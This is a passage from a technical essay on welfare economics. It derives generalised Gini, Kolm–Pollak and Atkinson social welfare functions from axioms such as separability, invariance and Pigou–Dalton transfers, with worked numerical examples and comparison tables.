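By itself, this equation would allow A(2) and A(3) to be any two positive numbers. But A(n) cannot fall as n rises, because no weight is negative, and that ties the two together. Suppose A(2) = 4. Since 8 is less than 9, A(8) is at most A(9), so 4³ ≤ A(3)² and A(3) is at least 8. Since 243 = 3⁵ is less than 256 = 2⁸, A(3)⁵ ≤ 4⁸, so A(3) is at most 9.19. Comparing 2¹⁹ with the slightly larger 3¹² raises the lower bound to 8.98. Higher powers of 2 and 3 lie closer and closer together in proportion to their size, and they squeeze A(3) to exactly 9. The same argument for any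 A(2) and any n gives

A(n) = n^δ,

for some number δ. The person in position k from the bottom therefore has the weight

w_k = [(n − k + 1)^δ − (n − k)^δ]/n^δ.

The weights never rise with rank if δ is at least 1, and they strictly fall if δ is above 1. Here δ is an exponent, whereas in Ben Porath and Gilboa's formula it multiplies the gaps. Donaldson and Weymark (1980) introduced the family in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*. Yitzhaki (1983) writes in *On an Extension of the Gini Inequality Index* that Nanak Kakwani reached the same index in 1980 from different assumptions, by extending Sen's measure of poverty.

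This result depends on the single-series requirement as well as on replication. The function f(p) = p/2 + p²/2 satisfies replication, but it gives the two best-off people weights in the ratio 3 to 5 in a population of two and 2 to 3 in a population of three, so no single series produces these weights.

Bossert's *An axiomatization of the single-series Ginis* (1990) gives a reason to use one series of weights for every population. Single-series functions are the only ones that yield both a relative and an absolute inequality measure with an aggregation property for high-income groups. This aggregation is possible because the best-off people in any population have the same relative weights as they would in a society of their own. Under the ordinary Gini function, the two best-off people in A, at 5 and 9, together have an equivalent of 6. Replacing both levels by 6 gives (1, 6, 6), which scores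 29/9, the same as A. The two worst-off people, at 1 and 5, have an equivalent of 2, but (2, 2, 9) scores only 25/9.

For the same reason, unaffected people can change the ranking of two options for a group only if they are better off than some of the group's members. Applying a series from the worst-off person up would reverse this, so that only unaffected people worse off than some members could matter. The cumulative weights would again be a power of n, but with an exponent between 0 and 1, so the direction of counting is a substantive choice.

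### What δ measures

For three people, the totals are 1, 2^δ and 3^δ. At δ = 3 they are 1, 8 and 27, so the weights from worst-off to best-off are 19/27, 7/27 and 1/27. A scores (19 + 35 + 9)/27, about 2.33, and B scores (57 + 28 + 5)/27, about 3.33.

| δ | Weights, worst-off to best-off | Score of A | Score of B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5 | 4 | A |
| about 1.67 | 0.49, 0.35, 0.16 | 3.67 | 3.67 | tie |
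| 2 | 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | 3.22 | 3.56 | B |
| 3 | 19/27, 7/27, 1/27 | 2.33 | 3.33 | B |
| growing without limit | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | B |

When δ is a whole number, the score is the expected level of the worst-off among δ people drawn at random with replacement. The probability that all δ draws come from position k or above is [(n − k + 1)/n]^δ. Subtracting the probability that they all come from above position k gives w_k. Three draws from A have 27 equally likely results, and the lowest level is 9 in one of them, 5 in seven and 1 in nineteen. For δ = 2, the World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls this score the "Sen mean".

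In a large population, a person's position r is expressed as a share of the population, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest. The weight at r, relative to an average weight of 1, is δ(1 − r)^(δ−1). The ratio of two people's weights determines how much of a transfer between them can be lost before it stops being an improvement (the "leaky bucket" test). Creedy and Subramanian, in *Exploring A New Class of Inequality Measures and Associated Value Judgements*, use this test to interpret the value judgements in a one-parameter Gini family. A transfer from the median person to someone at the 10th percentile remains an improvement if up to 44 percent is lost when δ = 2, and up to 69 percent when δ = 3. For a given δ, these limits depend only on the two positions, so they are the same whether the two people's incomes are almost equal or very far apart.

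The value of δ also determines where in the order transfers matter most. At δ = 2, the weights fall in equal steps. Above 2 the steps are largest at the bottom, and between 1 and 2 they are largest at the top, so at δ = 1.5 a transfer between neighbours near the top raises welfare more than the same transfer between neighbours near the bottom. Kolm's *principle of diminishing transfers* requires roughly the opposite. *Using the zeta function to explain downside and upside inequality aversion* treats how far a measure satisfies this principle as the essential difference between members of a parametric Gini family.

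Requiring the weights to rise in equal steps leads to δ = 2 only with further assumptions. Trannoy (1986), in *On Thon's Axiomatization of the Gini Index*, gave a short proof of a theorem that D. Thon had published in 1982. The theorem concerns an inequality index that is a weighted sum of incomes, with weights that rise in equal steps from the poorest person to the richest. It assumes that equalising transfers lower the index, that the index is 0 under perfect equality, and that its maximum for a given number of people does not depend on total income. If replicating the population also leaves the index unchanged, it must be the Gini coefficient G multiplied by a positive constant c. The theorem also assumes that the weights depend only on mean income and the number of people, which Trannoy called "not innocuous at all".

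The constant c does not affect which distribution is more unequal, but it does affect welfare comparisons. When c = 1, the function μ(1 − cG) ranks B above A, with scores of 3.56 and 3.22. When c = 1/2, it ranks A above B, with scores of 4.11 and 3.78. So equal steps and replication together do not determine how much total well-being to give up for equality. Adding the single-series condition does determine this, because among these functions only the mean (c = 0) and the ordinary Gini function (c = 1) come from a single series.

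### Other shapes

Someone who accepts replication but not the single series can choose f directly, and economists have used several shapes. Greselin, Pellegrino and Vernizzi (2020), in *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index*, give the weight for the Bonferroni index, an inequality measure from 1930, as −ln r. The corresponding welfare function averages the mean income of the poorest fraction p of the population over all p from 0 to 1. Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, use the mean of the worst-off fraction α, which gives everyone above the cut-off a weight of 0. *Gamma family characterization and an alternative proof of Gini estimator unbiasedness* (2025) contrasts Donaldson and Weymark's family with one proposed by Rolf Aaberge, which puts more emphasis on the upper part of the distribution.

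| Rule | Weight at the 10th percentile | At the median | At the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 2 (ordinary Gini) | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| δ = 3 | 2.43 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Bonferroni | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Mean of the worst-off quarter | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Aaberge's upper-end family, order 3 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Higher-order Gini, order 10 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The last row comes from *Higher-order Gini indices* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2025), a preprint that generalises the Gini in a different way from δ. The ordinary Gini deviation is half the expected gap between two random draws. The *n-th order Gini deviation* is the expected range of n draws (the highest minus the lowest) divided by n. Dividing it by the mean gives the n-th order Gini coefficient.

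They list twelve properties of the ordinary Gini deviation and need only four of them for their main theorem:

- The index is the expected value of some function of a fixed number of independent draws.
- Reversing the sign of every level leaves the index unchanged.
- The index of a sum of two comonotonic distributions is the sum of their indices.
- Small changes to everyone's level have only a small effect on the index.

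An index has these four properties if and only if it is a linear combination of Gini deviations of various orders. If the coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, it has all twelve properties, including that equalising transfers never raise it. The comonotonic condition, a relative of Weymark's axiom, implies that the index is a rank-weighted sum. The condition about draws then implies that the function generating the weights is a polynomial, and the condition about signs makes that polynomial symmetric. The range of three numbers is half the sum of their three pairwise gaps, so the third-order deviation equals the ordinary one, and the first new index is of order 4.

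The symmetry matters ethically. Wei (2025), in *Measure of Morality*, compares (10, 10, 10, 1) with (10, 1, 1, 1) and asks which an egalitarian should find more objectionable. Equality requires redistributing a larger portion of the total in (10, 1, 1, 1), but (10, 10, 10, 1) seems especially bad because a single person bears the whole burden. The distributions are mirror images, so every higher-order Gini deviation is the same for both. At δ = 2 the loss μ − ξ is also the same, 1.69. At δ = 3 the loss is 2.95 with one person left behind and 2.11 with one person far ahead, so a higher δ can represent the special concern for the isolated person. As a proportion of the mean, however, the loss is greater in (10, 1, 1, 1) until δ reaches about 6.5.

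Higher-order indices are better suited to detecting extremes at either end of the distribution. Han and colleagues illustrate this with household wealth data from the World Inequality Database for 2000 to 2023. By the ordinary coefficient, China, Canada and the United Kingdom have been about equally unequal since 2010, although the richest 1 percent and 10 percent hold larger shares in China. The tenth-order coefficient for China rises past those of Canada and the United Kingdom and approaches that of the United States. Han and colleagues present their indices as a complement to the ordinary Gini. A high order would be a strange choice for measuring welfare, because the welfare function approaches the mean as n grows. The weight at position r is 1 + (1 − r)^(n−1) − r^(n−1), which for large n is close to 1 for everyone except the very poorest and the very richest.

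### Ranking Lorenz curves

Aaberge derives the Gini from preferences over Lorenz curves. On A's Lorenz curve, the poorest third has 1/15 of the total and the poorest two-thirds have 6/15. On B's, the shares are 3/12 and 7/12. *Theoretical Foundations of Lorenz Curve Orderings* (Aaberge, 1993) set out two independence axioms, and the final version appeared in 2001 as *Axiomatic characterization of the Gini coefficient and Lorenz curve orderings*.

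The axioms are the conditions on vertical and horizontal averaging that Wei's theorem also uses. Aaberge explains the vertical one, which is easier to picture, with a tax reform. If two societies levy a proportional tax at the same rate and hand back the revenue in the same relative proportions, for example as equal payments, the reform should not change which society has the better distribution. A 50 percent tax with equal payments turns A into (3, 5, 7), whose Lorenz curve lies halfway between A's curve and the line of perfect equality.

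According to Aaberge, in a society with only two income levels, someone who accepts only vertical averaging will be more concerned about how many people are poor, while someone who accepts only horizontal averaging will be more concerned about the share of income that the poor receive.

Aaberge's first theorem uses the vertical averaging axiom to derive a rank-weighted sum of income shares. The second uses the horizontal averaging axiom to derive a sum whose weights depend on income shares. To prove that the two axioms together yield the Gini coefficient, Aaberge compares the sums on curves where a fraction of the population has nothing and the rest have equal incomes. The proof treats the sums as equal because they produce the same ranking, but two sums can give the same ranking without being equal.

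The first theorem is also false as stated. It requires the weights to form a continuous function on the whole interval from 0 to 1, and so to stay bounded. Wei's October 2026 paper considers the score

∫ r^(−p) L(r) dr, with p at least 1 and less than 2,

where L(r) is the income share of the poorest fraction r and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Since L(r) is never above r, the score is at most 1/(2 − p). It is linear in L, so it respects vertical averaging, and it also satisfies Aaberge's other conditions. But the weight on a person's income share grows without limit towards the bottom. At p = 1 this weight is −ln r, which is the Bonferroni weight, so an index from 1930 is already a counterexample.

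*Measure of Morality* repaired the theorem with an extra axiom that limits how quickly a curve can get worse as it moves away from perfect equality. Wei later said this repair looked "very ad hoc". The October proof does not need the extra axiom, because the two averaging axioms together imply the Gini order.

The counterexamples violate horizontal averaging because their scores are curved. Let F(t) be the share of the population, counted from the poorest, that holds the first t of total income. The score above is an average of H(F(t)) for a curved function H. If F changes by small amounts s_1 and s_2 in two separate places, the score changes by a curved function of s_1 plus a curved function of s_2. Horizontal averaging requires indifference surfaces to be flat in F, so the ranking can depend only on one weighted sum of s_1 and s_2, which is impossible for such a score. H must therefore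 be a straight line, which makes the weight r^(−p) constant and gives the Gini order. The full proof does not assume that the score is an integral. It also uses continuity to exclude rankings by the slope of the Lorenz curve at one of its ends, which is the income of the very poorest or the very richest relative to the mean.

Anyone who prefers δ = 3 has to reject horizontal averaging. For example, suppose that in one large society half the people have nothing and the other half have twice the mean, while in another, one person has three-quarters of all income and everyone else has a quarter of the mean. At δ = 3, both have an equivalent of a quarter of the mean. Averaging the first society horizontally with perfect equality leaves a quarter of the people with nothing and the rest with 1.33 times the mean. Doing the same to the second gives 62.5 percent of the people 0.4 times the mean and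 the rest twice the mean. The equivalents are now 0.56 and 0.48 of the mean, so the two societies are no longer tied. Few people will have a firm view on whether a tie should survive this operation, so the axiom is a weak reason to insist on δ = 2.

These results of Aaberge's and Wei's all concern rankings of normalised Lorenz curves, not levels of welfare. B's curve lies above A's everywhere, so every ranking that respects Lorenz dominance places B above A unless it is indifferent between them. Multiplying A by 100 does not change its curve, so (100, 500, 900) would still rank below (3, 4, 5), even though its worst-off person has 20 times as much as the best-off person in B.

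## How separability and invariance together fix the family

The choice of δ matters only to an evaluator who has already chosen a weighted sum of ordered levels. Separability and invariance axioms determine whether that form is right. A separability axiom means the ranking can be represented by a sum with one term per person, and an invariance axiom then allows very few functions for the terms. The table shows what each combination allows when there are at least three people and the ordering also satisfies continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity and the weak Pigou–Dalton principle.

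| | Translation invariance | Scale invariance (positive levels) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full separability | Kolm–Pollak; utilitarianism | Atkinson; utilitarianism | utilitarianism only |
| Rank-ordered separability | exponential functions with rank weights; generalised Gini | power means with rank weights; generalised Gini | generalised Gini only |

Full separability implies rank-ordered separability, so each entry in the upper row is the equal-weights case of the entry below it. Requiring the strict Pigou–Dalton principle would remove utilitarianism from the table and leave the top right cell empty.

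Applying one function from each cell to A = (1, 5, 9) shows how the columns differ. The last three rows use the ordinary Gini weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

| Function | ξ of A | ξ of A + 10, less 10 | ξ of 10 × A, divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolm–Pollak, κ = 0.1 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 2.08 |
| Geometric mean (Atkinson) | 3.56 | 4.64 | 3.56 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exponential with rank weights, κ = 0.1 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 1.58 |
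| Geometric mean with rank weights | 2.18 | 2.96 | 2.18 |
| Ordinary Gini | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.22 |

### The Atkinson family

Multiplying every level by b adds ln b to the logarithm of every level. A scale-invariant ranking of levels is therefore a translation-invariant ranking of their logarithms, and the derivation of the Kolm–Pollak family applies to the logarithms unchanged. Each person's term is either a multiple of ln u or a constant times exp(r ln u), which is u^r. The Pigou–Dalton principle excludes exponents above 1. Atkinson wrote the exponent as 1 − ε, which gives

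ξ(u) = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)), with ε above 0,

and the geometric mean when ε = 1.

Unlike κ, ε has no unit. An extra unit of well-being for a person at level u has a value proportional to u^(−ε), so the ratio of two people's levels determines their relative weights. At ε = 1, an extra unit is worth nine times as much for the person at 1 in A as for the person at 9, and the same would be true if their levels were 100 and 900. A is better than B = (3, 4, 5) when ε is below about 0.75, and worse when ε is above it. At ε = 2, the equivalents are 2.29 for A and 3.83 for B.

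ξ approaches the mean as ε approaches 0 and the minimum as ε grows. For ε above 1, ξ is at most n^(1/(ε−1)) times the worst-off person's level. This factor is 1.13 for three people at ε = 10.

The family needs positive levels. If ε is 1 or more, one person at zero brings ξ to zero whatever the others have, so (0, 1, 1) and (0, 100, 100) tie and strong Pareto fails. If levels can be negative, a continuous, scale-invariant sum must give a negative level t the value −c|t|^r, where c > 0 and r is the exponent it uses for positive levels. If r is below 1, a loss counts for less the further below zero a person already is. With signed square roots, (−9, −1) scores −4 and (−6, −4) scores −4.45, so an equalising transfer makes things worse. If r is above 1, equalising transfers between positive levels make things worse, and if r = 1, they make no difference. No fully separable ordering can therefore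 combine continuity, strong Pareto, scale invariance and the strict Pigou–Dalton principle once levels can have either sign. Kolm–Pollak functions work for all real levels.

The limit on the effect of measurement errors for generalised Gini functions applies to every function in the translation column, because it follows from translation invariance and strong Pareto alone. Atkinson functions have a proportional version of this limit, but they can magnify absolute errors. If an analyst records the worst-off person in A at 0.5 instead of 1, the geometric mean falls by 0.73, which is more than the 0.5 error. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* bounds the magnification for power means by the ratio of the highest possible level to the lowest.

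The two single-invariance columns are the ends of a continuum. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* shows that, for an intermediate ("centrist") inequality concept with a reference level d below 0, the separable functions are Atkinson functions applied to u − d. As d falls towards minus infinity and ε grows in proportion, they approach Kolm–Pollak functions. The equivalent of A is 4.50 with d = −100 and ε = 10, 4.48 with d = −1,000 and ε = 100, and 4.47 under Kolm–Pollak with κ = 0.1.

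The "both" column also includes any ranking that is invariant to rescaling around two different reference levels. Enlarging all levels around one reference level and then shrinking them around the other by the same factor shifts everybody by the same amount, so the ranking is translation invariant too.

### Curved functions with rank weights

The lower row of the table comes from a theorem in which d'Aspremont and Gevers combine results that Udo Ebert published in 1988. Suppose that an ordering for three or more people satisfies continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity, rank-ordered separability and the Pigou–Dalton principle. Then there are positive weights w_1 ≥ … ≥ w_n, which can be chosen to sum to 1, such that:

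- Under translation invariance, the equivalent is −(1/κ) ln[Σ w_k exp(−κu_(k))] for some κ above 0, or it is Σ w_k u_(k).
- Under scale invariance, with positive levels, the equivalent is [Σ w_k u_(k)^r]^(1/r) for some r that is at most 1 and not 0, or it is the product of the u_(k)^(w_k).
- Under both, the equivalent is Σ w_k u_(k).

The printed statement has the inequality in the exponential case the wrong way round, and in the power case it lists only exponents between 0 and 1. Negative exponents also qualify. For example, r = −1 gives a rank-weighted harmonic mean.

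The proof starts with lists that are already in order. Rank-ordered separability is full separability within this set, so the ladder construction still yields a sum. But not every combination of levels keeps the order, so Debreu's theorem applies only to small regions, such as the one with the worst-off person between 0 and 2, the middle person between 4 and 6 and the best-off between 8 and 10. The proof then joins the sums for overlapping regions. Anonymity no longer makes everybody's function the same, because swapping two people's levels takes a list out of the ordered set. The sum f_1(u_(1)) + … + f_n(u_(n)) therefore represents the ranking, with a separate function for each position.

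This representation is nearly unique. The ladders for all positions use the same exchange as their measuring rod, so the only free choices are the common size of a rung and the starting point of each ladder. Under translation invariance, the functions f_k(t + c) represent the same ranking as the functions f_k(t), and so

f_k(t + c) = α(c) f_k(t) + β_k(c).

The multiplier α(c) is the same for every position and, as in the Kolm–Pollak derivation, is either always 1 or equal to exp(λc). In the first case, every f_k is a straight line with its own slope w_k. In the second, f_k(t) = K_k[exp(λt) − 1]. Because the curvature λ comes from the common multiplier, only the constant K_k can differ between positions, so a hybrid function has a single κ for everyone and a separate weight for each rank.

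The Pigou–Dalton principle determines the order of the weights and the sign of λ. A small transfer from position j to a lower position i, between people at almost the same level, helps only if w_i is at least w_j, so the weights cannot rise with rank. If λ were positive, a unit would, before weighting, add more to welfare if it went to someone who already had more, by a factor that grows without limit as the gap widens. A wide enough gap would then make the transfer harmful, however steeply the weights fell. So λ must be negative, and κ = −λ.

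For scale invariance, applying the same steps to logarithms yields ln u or u^r. Only straight lines appear in both lists, which gives the last column. This derivation of the generalised Gini family differs from Weymark's, whose axiom about adding an income source combines the separability condition with both invariances.

The hybrids respond to both rank and distance. In A, under the ordinary Gini weights and κ = 0.1, a unit given to the worst-off person counts 2.49 times as much as one given to the middle person. The weights contribute a factor of 1.67 and the gap of 4 contributes a factor of 1.49. *Weighting income ranks and levels* (Berrebi and Silber, 1981) gave an early general formula of this kind, with the Atkinson, Kolm and Gini indices as special cases.

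Araar and Duclos (2001), in *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions*, combine the single-series weights with Atkinson's powers to get a function with two parameters, δ for aversion to unequal ranks and ε for aversion to unequal incomes. They start from a rank-weighted average of utilities that uses one series of weights for every population. They show that requiring the replication principle and a relative inequality index that equalising transfers never raise leaves only this two-parameter family. They wanted to address a drawback that Ben Porath and Gilboa acknowledged in linear measures, where the effect of a transfer depends on people's ranks but not on their absolute incomes.

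Araar and Duclos also interpret the function as average utility minus relative deprivation. With δ = 2 and square roots as utilities, the utilities in A are 1, 2.24 and 3. Compared with everyone, including themselves, the worst-off person falls short by 1.08 on average, the middle person by 0.25 and the best-off person by 0. Average deprivation is 0.444, and subtracting it from the average utility of 2.079 gives the rank-weighted score of 1.634, calculated from unrounded figures. The original Gini version measures shortfalls in income, so every thousand euros of a gap adds equally to deprivation.

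An exponential function with rank weights is more flexible, but it has drawbacks of both families. Its κ depends on the unit of well-being, as in a Kolm–Pollak function, and the well-being of unaffected people can change its rankings, as in a generalised Gini function.

### The mean, the minimum and an impossibility

Utilitarianism, counted as the Kolm–Pollak case κ = 0, is the only ordering that belongs to both main families. Under a generalised Gini function that satisfies strong Pareto, the equally distributed equivalent of (0, 0, t) is w_3 t with w_3 above 0, so it grows without limit as t grows. Under a Kolm–Pollak function with κ above 0, it never exceeds (1/κ) ln(3/2), which is 4.05 at κ = 0.1. An ordering has only one equivalent for each distribution, so no ordering with κ above 0 can belong to both families. For n people the bound is (1/κ) ln[n/(n − 1)], and the argument is the same.

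Maximin, which violates strong Pareto, is a generalised Gini function but only a limit of Kolm–Pollak functions. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* includes this limit in the Kolm–Pollak family, so under its definition the two families also share maximin.

A Kolm–Pollak equivalent exceeds the worst-off person's level by at most (ln n)/κ, however well off the others are. But a generalised Gini equivalent can exceed that level by up to (1 − w_1) times the gap between the best-off and the worst-off, which can be large even when w_1 is close to 1. For example, with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the distribution (0, 0, 1,000) has an equivalent of 10.

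The top right cell of the table is an impossibility theorem. No ordering for three or more people satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, full separability, translation invariance, scale invariance and the strict Pigou–Dalton principle. The theorem on rank weights implies that such an ordering would have to be a generalised Gini function. Full separability would then force its weights to be equal, which would make it indifferent to equalising transfers.

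Anyone who wants continuity and some priority for the worse-off must therefore give up full separability or one of the invariances. Keeping full separability means claiming that either the zero or the unit of well-being is meaningful. In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, Maskin cites Sen's suggestion that there may be a distinguished level below which misery dominates, and accepts that invariance to changes in both the zero and the unit would then be too strong.

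### Without continuity

Giving up continuity is another way out, but it admits few other orderings. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved the central result in 1978. As Sakamoto (2024) states it in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*, an ordering for three or more people that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, full separability and both invariances is leximin, leximax or weakly utilitarian. Leximax, the reverse of leximin, gives absolute priority to the best-off. A weakly utilitarian ordering prefers the larger sum and may break ties in any way that respects the axioms.

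The original proof is long. *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* (Sakamoto 2020) gives an elementary one that uses a single fraction, α. Take two people at levels a and b, with a below b, and move both to a + α(b − a). By strong Pareto, this is an improvement if α = 1 and a loss if α = 0, so there is a threshold in between. Together, the two invariances make the threshold the same for all a and b, since multiplying and adding can turn any such pair of levels into any other. Under rank-ordered separability, the threshold can still depend on the pair's positions in the ranking. With the ordinary Gini weights, it is 3/8 for the two worst-off of three people and 1/4 for the two best-off.

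Full separability makes the threshold the same for every pair. A threshold α strictly between 0 and 1 means that a unit is worth (1 − α)/α times as much to the lower person as to the higher. Full separability forces this ratio to be 1, for the same reason that it forces the weights of a generalised Gini function to be equal. So α = 1/2, which gives weak utilitarianism. The remaining thresholds are 0, which gives leximin, and 1, which gives leximax.

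The strict Pigou–Dalton principle excludes leximax but not every weakly utilitarian ordering. Ranking by the sum and breaking ties by leximin satisfies it, along with all the axioms in Deschamps and Gevers's theorem. This ordering ranks (5, 5, 5) above A because both sum to 15 and leximin breaks the tie, but it ranks A above (4.9, 5, 5), which sums to 14.9. It allows no loss in the sum for the sake of equality, not even 0.1, whereas leximin allows the loss of almost the whole sum. Without continuity, full separability and both invariances permit inequality aversion only as a tie-breaker or as an absolute priority.

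Rank-ordered separability again allows more rules. Sakamoto's *generalised leximin* rules divide the order from worst-off to best-off into consecutive blocks. They compare the weighted sums for the lowest block and move up a block whenever there is a tie. Blocks of one person each give leximin, and a single block gives a generalised Gini ranking, perhaps with a tie-breaker. One intermediate rule compares the worst-off first and then the sum of everyone else. It ranks (1, 5, 9) above (1, 6, 7), because 14 exceeds 13, whereas leximin ranks them the other way round. Sakamoto and Mori proposed another, which compares the means of successive quantiles.

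These rules are limits of generalised Gini functions. For any two distributions, the function with weights 1 − 2η, η and η ranks them by the worst-off and then by the sum of the others when η is small enough, unless they tie on both. The single-series weights lead to leximin instead as δ grows without limit.

A generalised leximin rule need not favour the worse-off at every step. Sakamoto gives a three-person example that compares the sum for the two worst-off and breaks ties in favour of the middle person. It ranks (1, 5, 9) above (3, 3, 9), although an equalising transfer leads from the first to the second. The 2020 paper states that the axioms, including Pigou–Dalton, hold if and only if the rule is a generalised leximin one. The example contradicts the "if" because the rule has this form but violates Pigou–Dalton. The 2024 version claims only that the axioms imply the form.

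The 2020 paper also assigns leximin to cases where only levels are comparable, and the generalised leximin rules to cases where both levels and differences are comparable. This assignment depends on reading invariance axioms as statements about measurement. In 2024 Sakamoto accepted Morreau and Weymark's point that these axioms drastically restrict the form of the ordering and do not express comparability itself.

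### The worst case over a set of weights

Many inequality-averse rules meet both invariances and continuity if the ordering need not satisfy even rank-ordered separability. Their general form comes from decision theory, where Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) studied a person who is unsure of the probabilities and judges each gamble by its lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997), by Ben Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, uses the same form for inequality, with people in place of events and ethical weights in place of probabilities.

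D'Aspremont and Gevers state the resulting theorem. An ordering satisfies weak Pareto, continuity, both invariances and convexity if and only if there is a closed, convex set of weight lists, each non-negative and summing to 1, such that the ordering ranks distributions by

the smallest value of λ_1 u_1 + … + λ_n u_n over all lists λ in the set.

*Convexity* means that moving part of the way towards a distribution that is at least as good never makes things worse. Without it, a welfare function that takes the largest value over a set of weights would also satisfy the other axioms, and it would favour the better-off.

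For three people, the possible weight lists form a triangle whose corners give all the weight to one person. Utilitarianism corresponds to the centre point, maximin to the whole triangle, and the ordinary Gini function to a hexagon whose corners are the six ways of assigning 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 to three people. Anonymity requires only that the set be symmetric, so many other shapes qualify. With two people, the only symmetric sets are segments around the midpoint, and all of them give generalised Gini functions. This is why the families differ so little in the theory of two-person distributions.

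A simple new member takes the lower of two generalised Gini scores, one with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the other with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Its set has nine corners. The middle person's weight is 0.4 if they are closer to the worst-off person and 0.2 if they are closer to the best-off. Suppose two people could have either (0, 6) or (1, 4). If a third person has 20 in both cases, the scores are 4.4 and 4.1, so (0, 6) is better. If the third person has 7, the scores are 2.6 and 2.8, so (1, 4) is better. The third person is the best-off throughout, so the reversal violates rank-ordered separability. One could read such a function as the judgement of a cautious committee whose members disagree about the weights and always adopt the lowest score.

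Ben Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted the larger family to evaluate policies with uncertain results. Suppose one unit can go to Ana or Ben, or a coin toss can decide who gets it. With two people, the ordinary Gini weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

| Policy | Expected Gini score | Gini score of expected levels | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets 1 whatever the coin shows | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
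| Ana gets 1 on heads, Ben on tails | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Both get 1 on heads, neither on tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The expected Gini score does not reflect the fairness of giving both people a chance, and the Gini score of expected levels does not reflect whether they end up equal. Their average reflects both, but it is not a rank-weighted sum of the four entries for person and coin side. If Ana gets 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and Ben 6 and 1, Ana has the higher expected level. Lowering her 10 to 6.5 leaves the order of the four entries unchanged but makes Ben's expected level higher, so their weights in the Gini score of expected levels switch. The average still belongs to the worst-case family, because both its parts are minima over weights and the sum of two such minima is again a minimum over weights.

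D'Aspremont and Gevers call the outcome "an embarrassment of riches" and look for further axioms to narrow it down. An evaluator who uses this family has to specify a whole set of weights, and the axioms place almost no restrictions on its shape.

### What enters when one axiom goes

The generalised Gini functions are the only welfare functions that satisfy all seven of these axioms: anonymity, strong Pareto, weak Pigou–Dalton, continuity, rank-ordered separability and the two invariances. Dropping any one axiom admits functions outside the family.

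| Axiom given up | A function that becomes possible | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Translation invariance | geometric mean with rank weights 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | if everyone in A gains 10, ξ rises by 10.78 |
| Scale invariance | exponential function with the same rank weights, κ = 0.1 | if all levels in A become ten times as large, ξ rises from 2.88 to 15.8 |
| Rank-ordered separability | the lower of two generalised Gini scores, as above | an unaffected best-off person can change the ranking |
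| Continuity | the worst-off first, then the sum of the others | (1.01, 1.01, 1.01) is better than (1, 5, 9) |
| Pigou–Dalton | weights 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 | moving 1 unit from the best-off to the worst-off lowers the score by 4/9 |
| Strong Pareto | weights 0.9, 0.3, −0.2 | raising the best-off person in A from 9 to 10 lowers the score by 0.2 |
| Anonymity | 0.9 × the ordinary Gini score + 0.1 × the lower of Ana's and Ben's levels | if Ana, Ben and a third person have 1, 5 and 9, the score is 3.0; if Ana and the third person swap levels, it is 3.4 |

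## Which trade-offs each family can express

The choice of axioms determines how much one person may lose so that another can gain. For small amounts, this is an *exchange rate*, the most units a better-off person can lose for each unit a worse-off person gains without making the outcome worse. The rate depends on the gap between the two people in Kolm–Pollak functions, and on their ranks in generalised Gini functions.

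### The price of a small gain

Kolm–Pollak functions rank distributions by −[exp(−κu_1) + … + exp(−κu_n)]. If a person at level a gains a small amount t, this sum rises by about κ exp(−κa) t. If a person at a higher level b loses s, it falls by about κ exp(−κb) s. The two changes cancel when

s/t = exp(κ(b − a)).

In A = (1, 5, 9) with κ = 0.1, the best-off person can lose 2.23 units for each unit the worst-off gains, so a transfer from the best-off to the worst-off is still an improvement if up to 55 percent of it is lost. This acceptable loss per unit gained doubles each time the gap between the two people widens by ln 2/κ, or 6.93 units.

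Under a generalised Gini function, an extra unit for the person in position k always adds w_k to the score if the ranking stays the same, so a unit for position i adds as much as w_i/w_j units for position j. With the ordinary Gini weights for three people (5/9, 3/9 and 1/9), a unit for the worst-off adds as much as five units for the best-off. Up to 80 percent of a transfer from the best-off to the worst-off can therefore be lost without lowering the score.

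| Distribution | Rate between best-off and worst-off, Kolm–Pollak (κ = 0.1) | Same rate, ordinary Gini |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 9) | 2.23 | 5 |
| (11, 15, 19) | 2.23 | 5 |
| (4.9, 5, 5.1) | 1.02 | 5 |
| (10, 50, 90) | 2,981 | 5 |

The third row shows how the families differ near equality. Moving from (5, 5, 5) to (4.9, 5, 5.1) lowers the Kolm–Pollak equivalent by 0.0003 and the ordinary Gini score by 0.044. Making the gaps ten times as large multiplies the Kolm–Pollak loss by about 100 and the Gini loss by 10. A Kolm–Pollak evaluator is therefore nearly utilitarian about small inequalities, whereas a Gini evaluator will accept a noticeably lower mean to remove even trivial ones.

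The Gini rate also jumps when two people swap ranks. Suppose Ana has 4.99, Ben has 5.01 and a third person has 9. A unit for Ana is worth 1.67 units for Ben. If Ana's level rises to 5.02, a unit for her is worth 0.6 units for Ben. The score doesn't jump, but an analyst who measures levels with some error may not know which of them has priority. The Kolm–Pollak rate passes smoothly through 1 as Ana overtakes Ben.

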